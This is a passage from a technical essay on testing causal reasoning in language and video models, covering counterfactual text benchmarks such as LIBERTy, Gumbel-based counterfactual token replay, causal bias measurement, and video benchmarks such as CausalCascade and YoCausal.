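A tester can score a written story about a steel ball and a pool in much the same way as a video. Text is easier in that a story can state that the ball is steel. But a story can also skip the moment when the ball lands, which a video of the pool would have to show. A few added words, such as a mention that the pool is frozen, can change what ought to happen. And people mostly want to test text about things like sex, education and illness, which affect one another more loosely than density affects sinking.

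### From edited reviews to generated CVs

Suppose a company uses a language model to rate job applicants and wants to know how much an applicant's sex affects the ratings. Several methods are meant to estimate this, but checking them requires pairs of applications that differ in the applicant's sex and in whatever follows from it. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark by Eldar Abraham and colleagues, obtained such pairs for restaurant reviews by having people edit each review to change one concept. It covers only four concepts, and an edited review shows how the editor imagines the change, which may differ from what the customer would have written after a different meal.

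Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the editors with SCMs. They wrote three:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Roots | Concepts that depend on them | What a model has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | Sex, race, age | Years in nursing, licence, department, seniority | No violence, verbal or physical |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Disease | Seven symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or flu |
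| CV screening | Personal statement | Sex, race, age | Education, socioeconomic status, experience, volunteering, certificates | Quality of the candidate |

Each graph also includes the quantity to predict as a variable. In the nurse graph, all seven other concepts affect the risk of violence. In the disease graph, the arrows run from the illness to the symptoms, so a model that reads the post has to infer a cause from its effects.

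Nearly every dependent concept is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise, rounded to a whole number. For a nurse's department, the rule is

Department = round(0.5 × Sex + 0.4 × Race + 0.4 + noise)

where 0 is family practice, 1 intensive care, 2 psychiatry and 3 emergency. Women count as 0 and men as 1, and race runs from 0 to 3. The rule for a candidate's quality multiplies the sum of education, volunteering, certificates and experience by 0.3 and adds noise. In the disease graph, headaches depend on the illness, sensitivity to light and a blocked nose.

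Treating race as a number from 0 to 3 makes little sense as social science. Toker and colleagues argue that the rules don't need to match reality, because the benchmark measures how a model reacts to a known change. This is a fair defence for testing explanations, but it means the benchmark isn't evidence about real nurses or job applicants.

The text has its own equation:

Text = GPT-4o(concept values, persona, template)

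A persona is a set of invented details, such as a nurse's decision to learn Spanish at 40. A template gives the structure of the text. For the CVs, Toker and colleagues derived 1,235 templates from 342 real personal statements. Personas and templates have no causes in the model, so they are exogenous noise, but the researchers have a record of them. They also set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word every time. (Hosted models can still vary slightly at this setting, so a tester should repeat a few prompts to check.)

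To produce a counterfactual text, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it using the recorded noise, and have GPT-4o write again from the same persona and template. In one printed example, an interview with James, an African American nurse in a psychiatric department, the counterfactual nurse is a woman who works in intensive care. African American is coded as 0, so James's department comes from 0.9 + noise. If the noise was 0.8, his sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. A woman with the same noise gets 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. If the noise had been 1.3, the sums would be 2.2 and 1.7, and both nurses would work in psychiatry.

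### Effects to keep and contamination

The two interviews differ in more than sex and department. James first trained for a more advanced licence and then found his calling in a more junior one, while the woman, who is not named, trained for the junior licence from the start. Both nurses took up Spanish, a detail that came from the persona.

Whether the department should also change in the pair depends on which effect the tester wants to measure. The total effect is how the prediction would differ had the nurse been a woman, with everything that follows from that, so the department should change. The direct effect is any difference in how the model treats men and women in the same job, so the department has to stay the same, along with every other concept that lies between sex and the prediction.

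The training history is contamination under either question, because the graph has no arrow from sex to it. The name is harder to classify. "James" must be removed if the nurse is a woman, and a woman's name would be an ordinary way to convey her sex. But names also suggest age, class and ethnicity, and omitting the name changes how personal the interview feels. A tester can use several names for each sex, matched on the age, class and ethnicity they suggest, and average the results.

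Toker and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite CVs under four different prompts and used the rewrites to estimate how each concept affects models' outputs. The prompt that mentioned only the concept to change gave the worst estimates. They write that the best prompt fixed that concept's causes and let its effects vary, but in their results a prompt labelled "Fix All" did slightly better. Despite its label, the printed version of that prompt doesn't fix everything, because it lists all the concepts with a warning that some may need adjusting. The comparison therefore suggests that telling the rewriting model about the other concepts helps, but it doesn't show which instruction is best.

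It is safer to calculate the concept values first, as LIBERTy does, and then check that both texts contain them. Thirteen annotators checked samples from the three datasets and found 98% of the intended values in the nurse interviews and 100% in the forum posts, but only 85% in the CVs. If omissions are independent, about a quarter of CVs would convey all eight values correctly.

### What LIBERTy found

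If a hiring model gives a candidate probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for the three ratings, and 10%, 50% and 40% after a change, the effect of that change is −10, 0 and +10 percentage points. Toker and colleagues compared such effects in five models with the estimates from eight explanation methods. The error distance in the table is 0 for a perfect method. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes, and the best score is 1.

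| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar texts, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find texts with similar concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Find texts with similar general meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept inside the model (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting ranks two changes correctly about as often as random guessing would, although earlier research had found it the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think it did well there because language models and human editors both make small edits to the original, so methods could score well on CEBaB by imitating an editor. The matching methods may also have an advantage in the new test because they search among texts that came from the same SCM and the same writer, GPT-4o, as the reference pairs. They may do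 less well where no such collection exists.

The pairs also show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. The next table adds up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities for the nurse interviews, so 0 means no reaction and 2 is the maximum:

| | Sex | Race | Age | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect under the SCM's rules | 1.27 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the texts | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
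| GPT-4o, without training | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1, without training | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that the two untrained models react weakly to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. The results for Llama 3.1 don't support this explanation, since the model reacts just as weakly to the department. GPT-4o's results fit it better for age and sex, but race has a stronger effect on the model's output than it has under the rules.

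These are total effects, which makes GPT-4o's figures hard to interpret. Sex and race both affect the department in this SCM, and the department strongly affects GPT-4o's output. The effects of sex and race on that output could therefore come partly or entirely from the new department in the counterfactual text. Separating out the department's contribution would require pairs that change sex or race but keep the department fixed. GPT-4o also had no access to the SCM's invented rules, so a difference from the first row isn't an error.

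### Replaying the same randomness

Most people use language models with some randomness. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Running the model again with a changed prompt makes a new random draw, but a counterfactual has to keep the original one.

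Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a model whose output names blue as its favourite colour and describes blue as the colour of the sea. If someone changes the favourite colour to purple and the model regenerates the rest with new randomness, the text might go on to thank the user for asking. With the original randomness, it goes on to describe purple as the colour of lavender.

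Their method relies on the Gumbel-max construction. For each token *t*, the sampler draws a random number *g*(*t*) from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then chooses

the token with the largest ln *p*(*t*) + *g*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the token's probability. A computer can produce each *g* from an ordinary random number *u* between 0 and 1 as −ln(−ln *u*). With this distribution, every token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. All the randomness is now in the values of *g*, which the tester can save and reuse after changing the text.

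Suppose a model has written "The stone fell into the pool with a" and the next word is "splash" with probability 0.6 or "plop" with probability 0.4. If "stone" becomes "pebble", the probabilities switch to 0.4 and 0.6. (The numbers are invented.) The logarithms of 0.6 and 0.4 are −0.51 and −0.92. Here are two possible draws of the noise:

| Noise for "splash" | Noise for "plop" | Sums for the stone | Word | Sums for the pebble | Word |
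|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.69 and −0.62 | splash | 0.28 and −0.21 | splash |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.21 and −0.42 | splash | −0.62 and −0.01 | plop |

The stone gets "splash" both times, but the pebble keeps it only in the first row, where the noise favoured "splash" strongly enough to outweigh the new probabilities.

"Splash" wins for the stone in 60% of possible draws and for the pebble in 40%. Every draw in which it wins for the pebble is also a win for the stone. So if the stone got "splash", the chance that the pebble would have got it too with the same draw is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. With a new draw for the pebble, the chance would be only 40%.

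A different sampler can have the same probabilities but produce a different counterfactual. For example, it might list the words from most to least likely and draw a single number between 0 and 1. For the stone, a number below 0.6 gives "splash" and anything higher gives "plop". For the pebble, "plop" comes first in the list, so a number below 0.6 gives "plop". Every number that gives "splash" for the stone gives "plop" for the pebble, so the counterfactual chance of "splash" is zero instead of 67%.

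No amount of text collected from each prompt could distinguish these two samplers. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the same general point and defend their choice of Gumbel noise mainly by its long use in models of how people choose. Chatzi and colleagues prefer it for a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. For example, if the probability of "splash" had risen from 0.6 to 0.7, the replay would always keep "splash".

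Testers can say what a sampler would have done if they run it themselves, but they have to assume a noise model for text from a company's server.

Stability keeps the two texts similar, but only word by word. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), which builds on the work of Chatzi and colleagues, points out that this kind of replay always raises the probability of the token the model chose the first time. If the model picked option A and the tester then swaps the meanings of A and B, the replay still favours the letter A. Each noise value is also tied to a position in the text, so if the new version contains one extra word, every later word gets noise that originally applied to a different part of the sentence.

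The replay takes little computation. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the noise when they need it. Ravfogel and colleagues work with text whose noise wasn't saved, so they infer noise that is consistent with the words. They used this method to study changes to the models themselves and found that an edit aimed at one feature, such as gender, also altered unrelated completions.

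Many tests don't need any of this. A tester can estimate the average effect of changing "stone" to "pebble" by generating a few hundred continuations of each sentence and comparing how often "splash" appears.

### Causes that the graph leaves out

Suppose a tester asks a model to continue a story in which a man falls from a tenth-floor window. The graph has an arrow from the fall to an injury, and the rule is that he gets hurt. Here are four possible continuations, with two ways of scoring them. One scoring method requires the exact outcome the rule predicts. The other fails a text only if it contains a forbidden combination, here a man who hits hard ground after a long fall and is unhurt.

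| Continuation | Exact outcome | Forbidden combination |
|---|---|---|
| He hits the pavement and breaks both legs | Pass | Pass |
| He hits the pavement, gets up and walks to work | Fail | Fail |
| He lands in a firefighters' net, unhurt | Fail | Pass |
| The story ends before he lands | Fail | Pass |

As the net shows, exact scoring penalizes a sensible story for adding a cause that the tester didn't think of. If the test instead checks for forbidden combinations, a model can avoid them all by never saying what happened, as in the last row.

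Forbidding less also makes a test easier to pass by luck. The pool has three yes-or-no outcomes, which can combine in eight ways, and the rules allow only one combination for each setting. A generator that picks outcomes at random gets all three right 12.5% of the time. If the tester forbids only two things, an object wrongly sinking or floating and a splash without ripples, three combinations are allowed for each setting and the random generator passes 37.5% of the time.

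It helps to report both scores along with how often the text adds a cause. Suppose that, out of 100 stories, 60 end in injury, 30 add a net and 10 have an unexplained escape. The exact score is 60% and the forbidden-combination score is 90%. Of the 70 stories without a net, 86% follow the rule. The 86% figure has the same selection problem as a per-protocol analysis, because the model's output determined which stories had a net.

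A tester who wants exact scores can use the prompt to rule out alternatives, for instance by stating that the man lands on concrete and nothing breaks his fall. But no list of exclusions is complete, and a longer one makes the story less open-ended. For tests of open-ended writing, it's better to forbid a few clear contradictions, require the text to state the outcome, and have the judge record any added cause. Someone must then decide whether that cause could produce the outcome, because a story might attribute the man's survival to something that couldn't save him, such as a lucky coin in his pocket.

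Added causes can also spoil a comparison when everything in both texts is possible. In one LIBERTy example, the only intended change is that a digital marketer's socioeconomic status rises from low to medium, but the new statement also says that she has led teams, which the original doesn't mention. Leadership isn't in the graph, so if a hiring model favors the new statement, the reason could be her leadership experience rather than her socioeconomic status. Asking a judge to list every fact that appears in only one of the two texts would catch this.

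### Asking for causes from effects

In a pool test, the tester sets the root variables and reads the outcomes. A language model will also describe the root variables when given an outcome. For example, someone can write that an object fell into a pool with a splash and ask the model to describe the object.

The tester can still get an answer from the SCM, but it is a conditional probability, not the effect of an intervention. Three of the eight settings produce a splash. The object is dense in all three, large in two and fast in two. If all eight settings are equally common, a model should therefore always describe a dense object and make it fast about two-thirds of the time. In the earlier archive of film clips, where people mostly threw the dense objects fast, 95% of the splashes came from fast throws. So to score this kind of request, the tester has to specify how common the root values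 are, as well as the rules.

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) examines how this flexibility affects tests of bias. An ordinary prediction program receives facts about real people and adds only a prediction. A language model can also generate the facts, so it has its own version of every rule in the graph. To find out which of these rules produces a bias, Plečko replaces the real-world rules with the model's in stages. In a test on marijuana use, the model first receives the race, sex, age, education and income of real survey respondents and supplies only whether they use marijuana. It then supplies education and income as well, and finally generates every characteristic itself. At each stage, Plečko splits the difference in marijuana use between racial groups into a direct effect of race, an effect through education and income, and an association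 that comes from age and sex.

He tested ten open models on three American surveys. In the marijuana survey, belonging to a minority directly lowers the rate of marijuana use by 3.8 percentage points. When Gemma 3 27B supplied education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect was instead an increase of 4.3 points. Not every error followed a familiar stereotype. Belonging to a minority raises respondents' risk of diabetes both directly and through factors such as income and exercise, but both effects were reversed in the people Qwen 3.5 27B invented.

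In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) address requests that run from effects to causes, which Plečko had earlier left for later work. One of their examples gives a 40-year-old applicant's education, job and salary and asks for the applicant's sex. They stress that the answer is a prediction, because a salary doesn't cause a person's sex.

Their method first estimates how the attributes are distributed in a real population. The user then chooses which causal effects to remove, and can keep some paths as a "business necessity", a term from discrimination law. For example, the user might allow sex to affect salary through education but not directly. Deciding path by path is more flexible than the earlier choice between total and direct effects. The program adjusts the population accordingly, draws the requested values from it, and gives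 them to the language model to put into a story.

If the user removes every effect of sex, salary no longer provides information about the applicant's sex. The program then picks the sex according to the shares of men and women among people with the same background characteristics, such as age.

Okanović and colleagues tried this with four language models. When they removed all the effects, the remaining difference between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. This is roughly what one would expect, because the program had already chosen the values and the models only had to write them down. The result shows that the models can follow such instructions, but it doesn't show that their own assumptions about men and women have changed. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that a story with the right salary can still describe the applicant in stereotyped ways.

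## What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose a clip of a large steel ball thrown into a pool shows no ripples. The ball may have vanished in mid-air, so the rules for splashes never applied. It may have hit the water without a splash, which breaks the rule for Splash. Or it may have made a splash that left the water flat, which breaks the rule for Ripples. A score that only counts missing ripples is the same in all three cases. To learn what went wrong, a tester has to find the first point where the clip departs from what should have happened.

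### Finding the first failure

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, do this for longer chains of events. Their benchmark, CausalCascade, has 50 scenes made in the 3D program Blender. In one of them, a ball rolls along a seesaw, the seesaw tips, and a second ball knocks over some dominoes. A physics simulation supplies the correct course of events, and a graph for each scene records which event directly leads to which. (Each graph describes a single run, unlike the pool graph, whose variables can take different values.)

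Nine open image-to-video models received the opening frame of every scene with one of three prompts. The shortest prompt lists the objects, their masses and other physical properties. The second adds the event that starts the chain. The third describes everything that happens, including the objects' final positions, but leaves out the masses.

An AI judge and an object-tracking program then answered 872 questions about the scenes: whether each event happened, in what order, what led to what, how it ended, and whether the objects and the camera stayed consistent. They agreed with a human reviewer on 89 of 100 sampled questions. Another program measured how well the motion overlapped with the simulation, by dividing the area that moves in both videos by the area that moves in either. These are the averages for the nine models, where 1 is a perfect score:

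| | Physical properties only | Plus the first event | Whole chain described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event score | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.325 |
| Motion in the right place | 0.194 | 0.216 | 0.258 |
| Motion in the right place at the right time | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a fuller prompt helps a model show what should happen more than how it should happen.

The event score is the average over the five kinds of question, so a video in which nothing moved should score 0.20, with full marks for consistency and none for the rest. With the shortest prompt, seven of the nine models scored below that. Fuller prompts tended to make the scenes less stable. With them, Wan2.1's score for showing the right events rose from 0.20 to 0.67, but its consistency score fell from 0.63 to 0.47.

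The last row of the table probably understates how well the models did. A tiny difference at the start can change the path of a ball falling through a grid of pegs, but only the simulated path counts as correct. Timing explains some of the mismatch, since stretching and compressing the videos to fit raised the last figure from 0.067 to 0.104. Clip length may matter too. The simulated scenes last about 7.8 seconds on average, but four of the models produced clips of only about five seconds, too short to show how some scenes end. Those four came fifth to eighth on the event score with the shortest prompt.

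To locate the first failure, Li and colleagues watched 90 videos from four of the scenes, two with dominoes and two with peg boards. All 90 went wrong somewhere:

| First thing to go wrong | Videos |
|---|---|
| An event is missing or happens wrongly | 43 |
| Objects, structures or the camera are inconsistent | 33 |
| An event has the wrong cause | 8 |
| Events happen in the wrong order or repeat | 4 |
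| The ending is wrong or doesn't last | 2 |

The first two rows contain 84.4% of the videos. Li and colleagues call these failures foundational, because a causal link can't be tested unless a video shows stable objects and the events the link connects. Their reasoning is convincing for the 33 inconsistent videos. CogVideoX-Fun distorted the structures in all ten of its videos, and if a seesaw is melting, we can't determine how a ball should affect it.

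It is less convincing for the other 43 videos. If a ball hits a domino and the domino stays upright, the missing event and the broken causal link are the same fault, but the coding rules count it as a missing event. They also count a seesaw that tips the wrong way as a missing event. Objects responded wrongly to forces or contact in 47 of the 90 videos. The share of videos that failed before any causal link came into play is therefore between 37% and 84%.

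In 12 videos, an event happened without the step that should have caused it. In HunyuanVideo's clip, for example, the dominoes began to move before the ball reached them. In the pool example, this would be a splash that starts before the stone lands. A test that records only whether a stone and a splash appear would count that clip as correct, so it is worth asking the judge which came first.

### Changing one thing in the scene

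CausalCascade also has 2,832 variants of its scenes. Each changes one object's mass (1,469 variants), position (747) or size (290), or deletes the object (326). Li and colleagues reran the simulation for every variant and tested the models on 225 of them. The videos of the original scene and its variant start from the same seed, so the randomness stays fixed, as it should for a counterfactual.

One score measures whether the right motion appears or disappears after the change. At the pool, for example, replacing a foam ball with a steel one should add spray. The other measures whether the remaining motion, such as the ball's path through the air, stays the same. The best scores across all models and kinds of change were 0.055 on the first and 0.30 on the second.

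A model that returned the same video twice would get zero on the first score, so 0.055 shows very little response to the changes. The second score is harder to interpret because it also falls when the motion was in the wrong place to begin with. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, the best model on this score, scored between 0.25 and 0.30, but its motion in single videos overlapped with the simulation by only 0.31. Its score would probably have been about as low if it had returned the same video twice and so disturbed nothing.

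The individual cases are better evidence that models change things they shouldn't. When one support was missing from a scene, Cosmos3-Nano added many unrelated balls.

A change in mass isn't visible in the opening frame, so the prompt has to state the mass in kilograms. In one pair, a barrel should have settled on the other side after its mass changed, but Wan2.2-I2V-A14B generated nearly the same rocking motion both times. The model may simply not have used the number.

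The models did only a little better when they could see the change. Averaged over the nine models, the score for responding to a change was 0.028 for mass, which isn't visible, and between 0.033 and 0.036 for the three visible changes. If responses depended mainly on how visible a change is, as Cai and colleagues suggested for *What-If World*, the gap would probably be larger. However, all the scores are so close to zero that there is little room for a larger gap.

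### How many settings a pass needs

A pass is easier to misread than a failure because many different rules can produce the same correct clips. The pool has three yes-or-no causes and therefore eight settings. A rule for Splash assigns a yes or a no to each setting, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Every setting that the tester checks eliminates half of the remaining ones:

| Settings tested | Rules that still fit |
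|---|---|
| 0 | 256 |
| 1 | 128 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |

Suppose a generator correctly draws a splash for a small stone thrown fast and no splash for a small feather dropped slowly. The 64 rules that fit both results include the correct one, but also "dense objects splash", "fast objects splash" and "only small, fast objects splash".

The tester can manage with fewer settings by assuming that making an object denser, larger or faster never prevents a splash. Only 20 of the 256 rules meet this condition, and four well-chosen settings are enough to single out the pool rule:

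| Setting | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Large, dense, slow | Splash | A large, dense, fast object splashes too |
| Small, dense, fast | Splash | The same |
| Small, dense, slow | No splash | A small, light, slow object doesn't splash either |
| Large, light, fast | No splash | No light object splashes |

The assumption is reasonable for water, but it has to be true of the generator, which may have learned odd associations from its training data. Testing all eight is safer if the budget allows.

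A generator's output also varies from clip to clip, so one clip per setting isn't enough. To be 95% confident that a generator gets a setting right at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 29 correct clips in a row. For eight settings, that comes to 232 clips, compared with about 35 per SCM in VACT.

Even a perfect result in all eight settings leaves part of the graph untested. One generator might draw ripples because there is a splash, and another because the object is dense and either large or fast. Their clips would agree in every setting, since the roots determine the splash. To tell the two generators apart, the tester has to intervene on the splash. With an image-to-video model, the tester can, for example, start from a frame just after the stone has landed and edit out the splash. Under the pool rules, the water should then stay flat.

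### When good behaviour requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of an agent's environment from the agent's decisions alone, if the agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of interventions. The agent observes part of its environment, is told what each intervention has changed, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of the best possible. The reconstructed model covers everything that affects the payoff, and it is exact if the regret is zero.

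A bet on the pool illustrates how the proof works. The agent wins a point for correctly predicting whether there will be a splash, without seeing the throw. The objects come from the same stock as before, in which a quarter splash when thrown slowly. With probability *r*, the experimenter throws an object slowly. Otherwise a machine makes a splash, whatever the object. The chance of a splash is

0.25*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 − 0.75*r*

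A perfect agent bets on a splash as long as the probability of a splash is above one half, so it switches to "no splash" when *r* passes 2/3. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the unknown probability as 1 − 1/(2*r*) = 0.25. Other mixtures of interventions reveal the other probabilities and the arrows.

Suppose the agent isn't perfect but never loses more than 0.02 points per bet on average. It may then switch anywhere between *r* = 0.653 and *r* = 0.68, so the observer's estimate will be between 23% and 26%. In general, errors in the estimates grow in proportion to the regret while it is small, and the observer may miss weak arrows.

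The theorem has two formal assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect the things that determine the payoff. This is true of a prediction but not of most things a robot does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment. The second assumption is that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, because otherwise the agent could do well without learning anything about it.

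A video generator can satisfy both if the tester treats each clip as a prediction about a real pool. But an ordinary test falls short of the theorem's other conditions:

| What the theorem needs | What a pool test provides |
|---|---|
| Interventions on every variable that affects the payoff, in all mixtures | Eight combinations of three root values |
| Low regret under each intervention | An average score over a sample of clips |
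| An agent that knows what has changed | A prompt that the generator may not follow |

The second row matters because a generator that is perfect in seven settings and always wrong in the eighth still averages 88%, even though its regret in the eighth is as high as possible. The theorem covers only "almost all" environments, which leaves out finely balanced exceptions. Rules without noise, like those for the pool, may be too special a case for the theorem to cover.

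Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer interventions has still learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. Their theorem is about the information contained in an agent's decisions, and it doesn't imply that the agent stores anything resembling a graph. An agent that looked up the right bet for every mixture in an enormous table would also meet the theorem's conditions.

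### Missing knowledge or weak rendering

Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions, but this doesn't guarantee that a generator with such a model will use it well. If a generator draws a steel ball falling into water without a splash, it may not have learned what steel does to water. Or it may have learned this but failed to use the word "steel" in the prompt, or been unable to draw the splash.

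Li and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation and argue that current models can't maintain a persistent physical world. Their strongest evidence is that the models barely responded to visible changes in the opening frame, which weak prompt-following can't explain. The models also still failed when the prompt described every event.

That last result is ambiguous, however. Describing the whole chain closes only about a sixth of the gap between the average event score and a perfect one, so most of the shortfall remains even when a model no longer has to work out what happens next. That would fit a problem with following the prompt or drawing the scene. So would the distorted seesaws and the VACT result, where only about six in ten of the requested conditions appeared. Li and colleagues could reply that knowing a ball hits a domino is different from knowing how the domino then falls,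 and that a world model should provide the second kind of knowledge.

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests video models without having them generate anything. It plays real videos forwards and backwards, adds the same random noise to both versions, and measures how well a model can remove it. Models generally do this better for videos to which they assign a higher probability, so the test uses the size of the error as a measure of surprise. A model that has learned how events unfold should have a larger error on the backward version.

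Across 1,232 videos, the 13 open models gave the backward version a higher surprise score 41% to 59% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. People identified the direction correctly 79% of the time. Reversing a video also changes things that have little to do with cause and effect, such as the direction cars drive. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the rate for videos without a clear cause and effect from the rate for videos with one, such as a hammer shattering a vase. The difference was 5.9 percentage points for the best model and 8.7 for people.

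The models produce no video in this test, so poor drawing can't explain the low scores. Trouble following prompts probably can't either, because three of the models got similar results with an empty prompt. This supports the view that the models lack some of the knowledge.

But the measure has problems. On 500 everyday clips, HunyuanVideo gave the backward version the higher surprise score only 26% of the time. A model that couldn't distinguish forward from backward would score about 50%, so something other than causation must be lowering the backward clips' surprise scores. The subtraction removes that influence only if it is equally strong in both groups of videos. The differences are also small for the sample size. If the two groups are about equally large, a difference of 5.9 points is only about twice its standard error. Xie and colleagues also say that they test for visible cause and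 effect, not for SCMs or interventions.

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model instead. Richens and Everitt describe a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Researchers might similarly find a representation of density in a video generator and switch it from foam to steel. If a splash then appeared, that would be good evidence that the generator uses density. If it didn't, it would still be unclear whether the generator lacks the rule or can't draw the result.

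On the present evidence, each explanation is probably right for some failures. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to plan a robot's movements from generated video, because the video is wrong either way. It matters more to a developer, who has to decide whether to work on the model's prompt-following, picture quality or modeling of physics.

### Checking a score against other evidence

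A tester can also check whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing and differs from measures of something else. To check their ranking of the 13 models, Xie and colleagues had each model generate 60 videos. Forty people then compared the videos in pairs and judged which showed the more plausible cause and effect.

They report the agreement as Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders:

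| Compared with | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 0.67 | 83% |
| LikePhys, a test of intuitive physics | 0.51 | 76% |
| Number of parameters | 0.66 | 83% |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.10 | 55% |

The ranking agrees with people's judgments of causation and has little to do with how attractive the videos are, which is roughly what one would hope for. The comparison with human judgments is the most valuable because it uses generated videos and a completely different method. LikePhys, like this test, measures how well models remove noise, so some of the agreement between the two may come from the shared method.

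The correlation with the number of parameters is a concern because larger models tend to be better at most things, so any score that reflects general ability might agree with human preference. We can check this by comparing only models of similar size. Grouping the models into those with up to 3.5 billion parameters, those with 5 billion, and those with 13 or 14 billion gives 19 such pairs. People and the benchmark agree on 15 of them, or 79%, which is close to the 83% for all pairs. Size therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the agreement, although 19 pairs is a small number, and people and the benchmark agree on only one of the three pairs of models with 5 billion parameters.

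Six of the models in CausalCascade are the same as, or close relatives of, models that Xie and colleagues tested. With the shortest prompt, CausalCascade's event scores put Wan2.2-A14B first, followed by Wan2.1-14B, LTX-Video-13B, HunyuanVideo, Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-Fun. The YoCausal ranking is the same, except that CogVideoX1.5-5B, the relative of CogVideoX-Fun, comes ahead of Wan2.2-5B. The agreement is encouraging for both benchmarks, but the order also runs from the largest models to the smallest, and the two that swap places both have 5 billion parameters. A comparison among models of equal size would be more informative.
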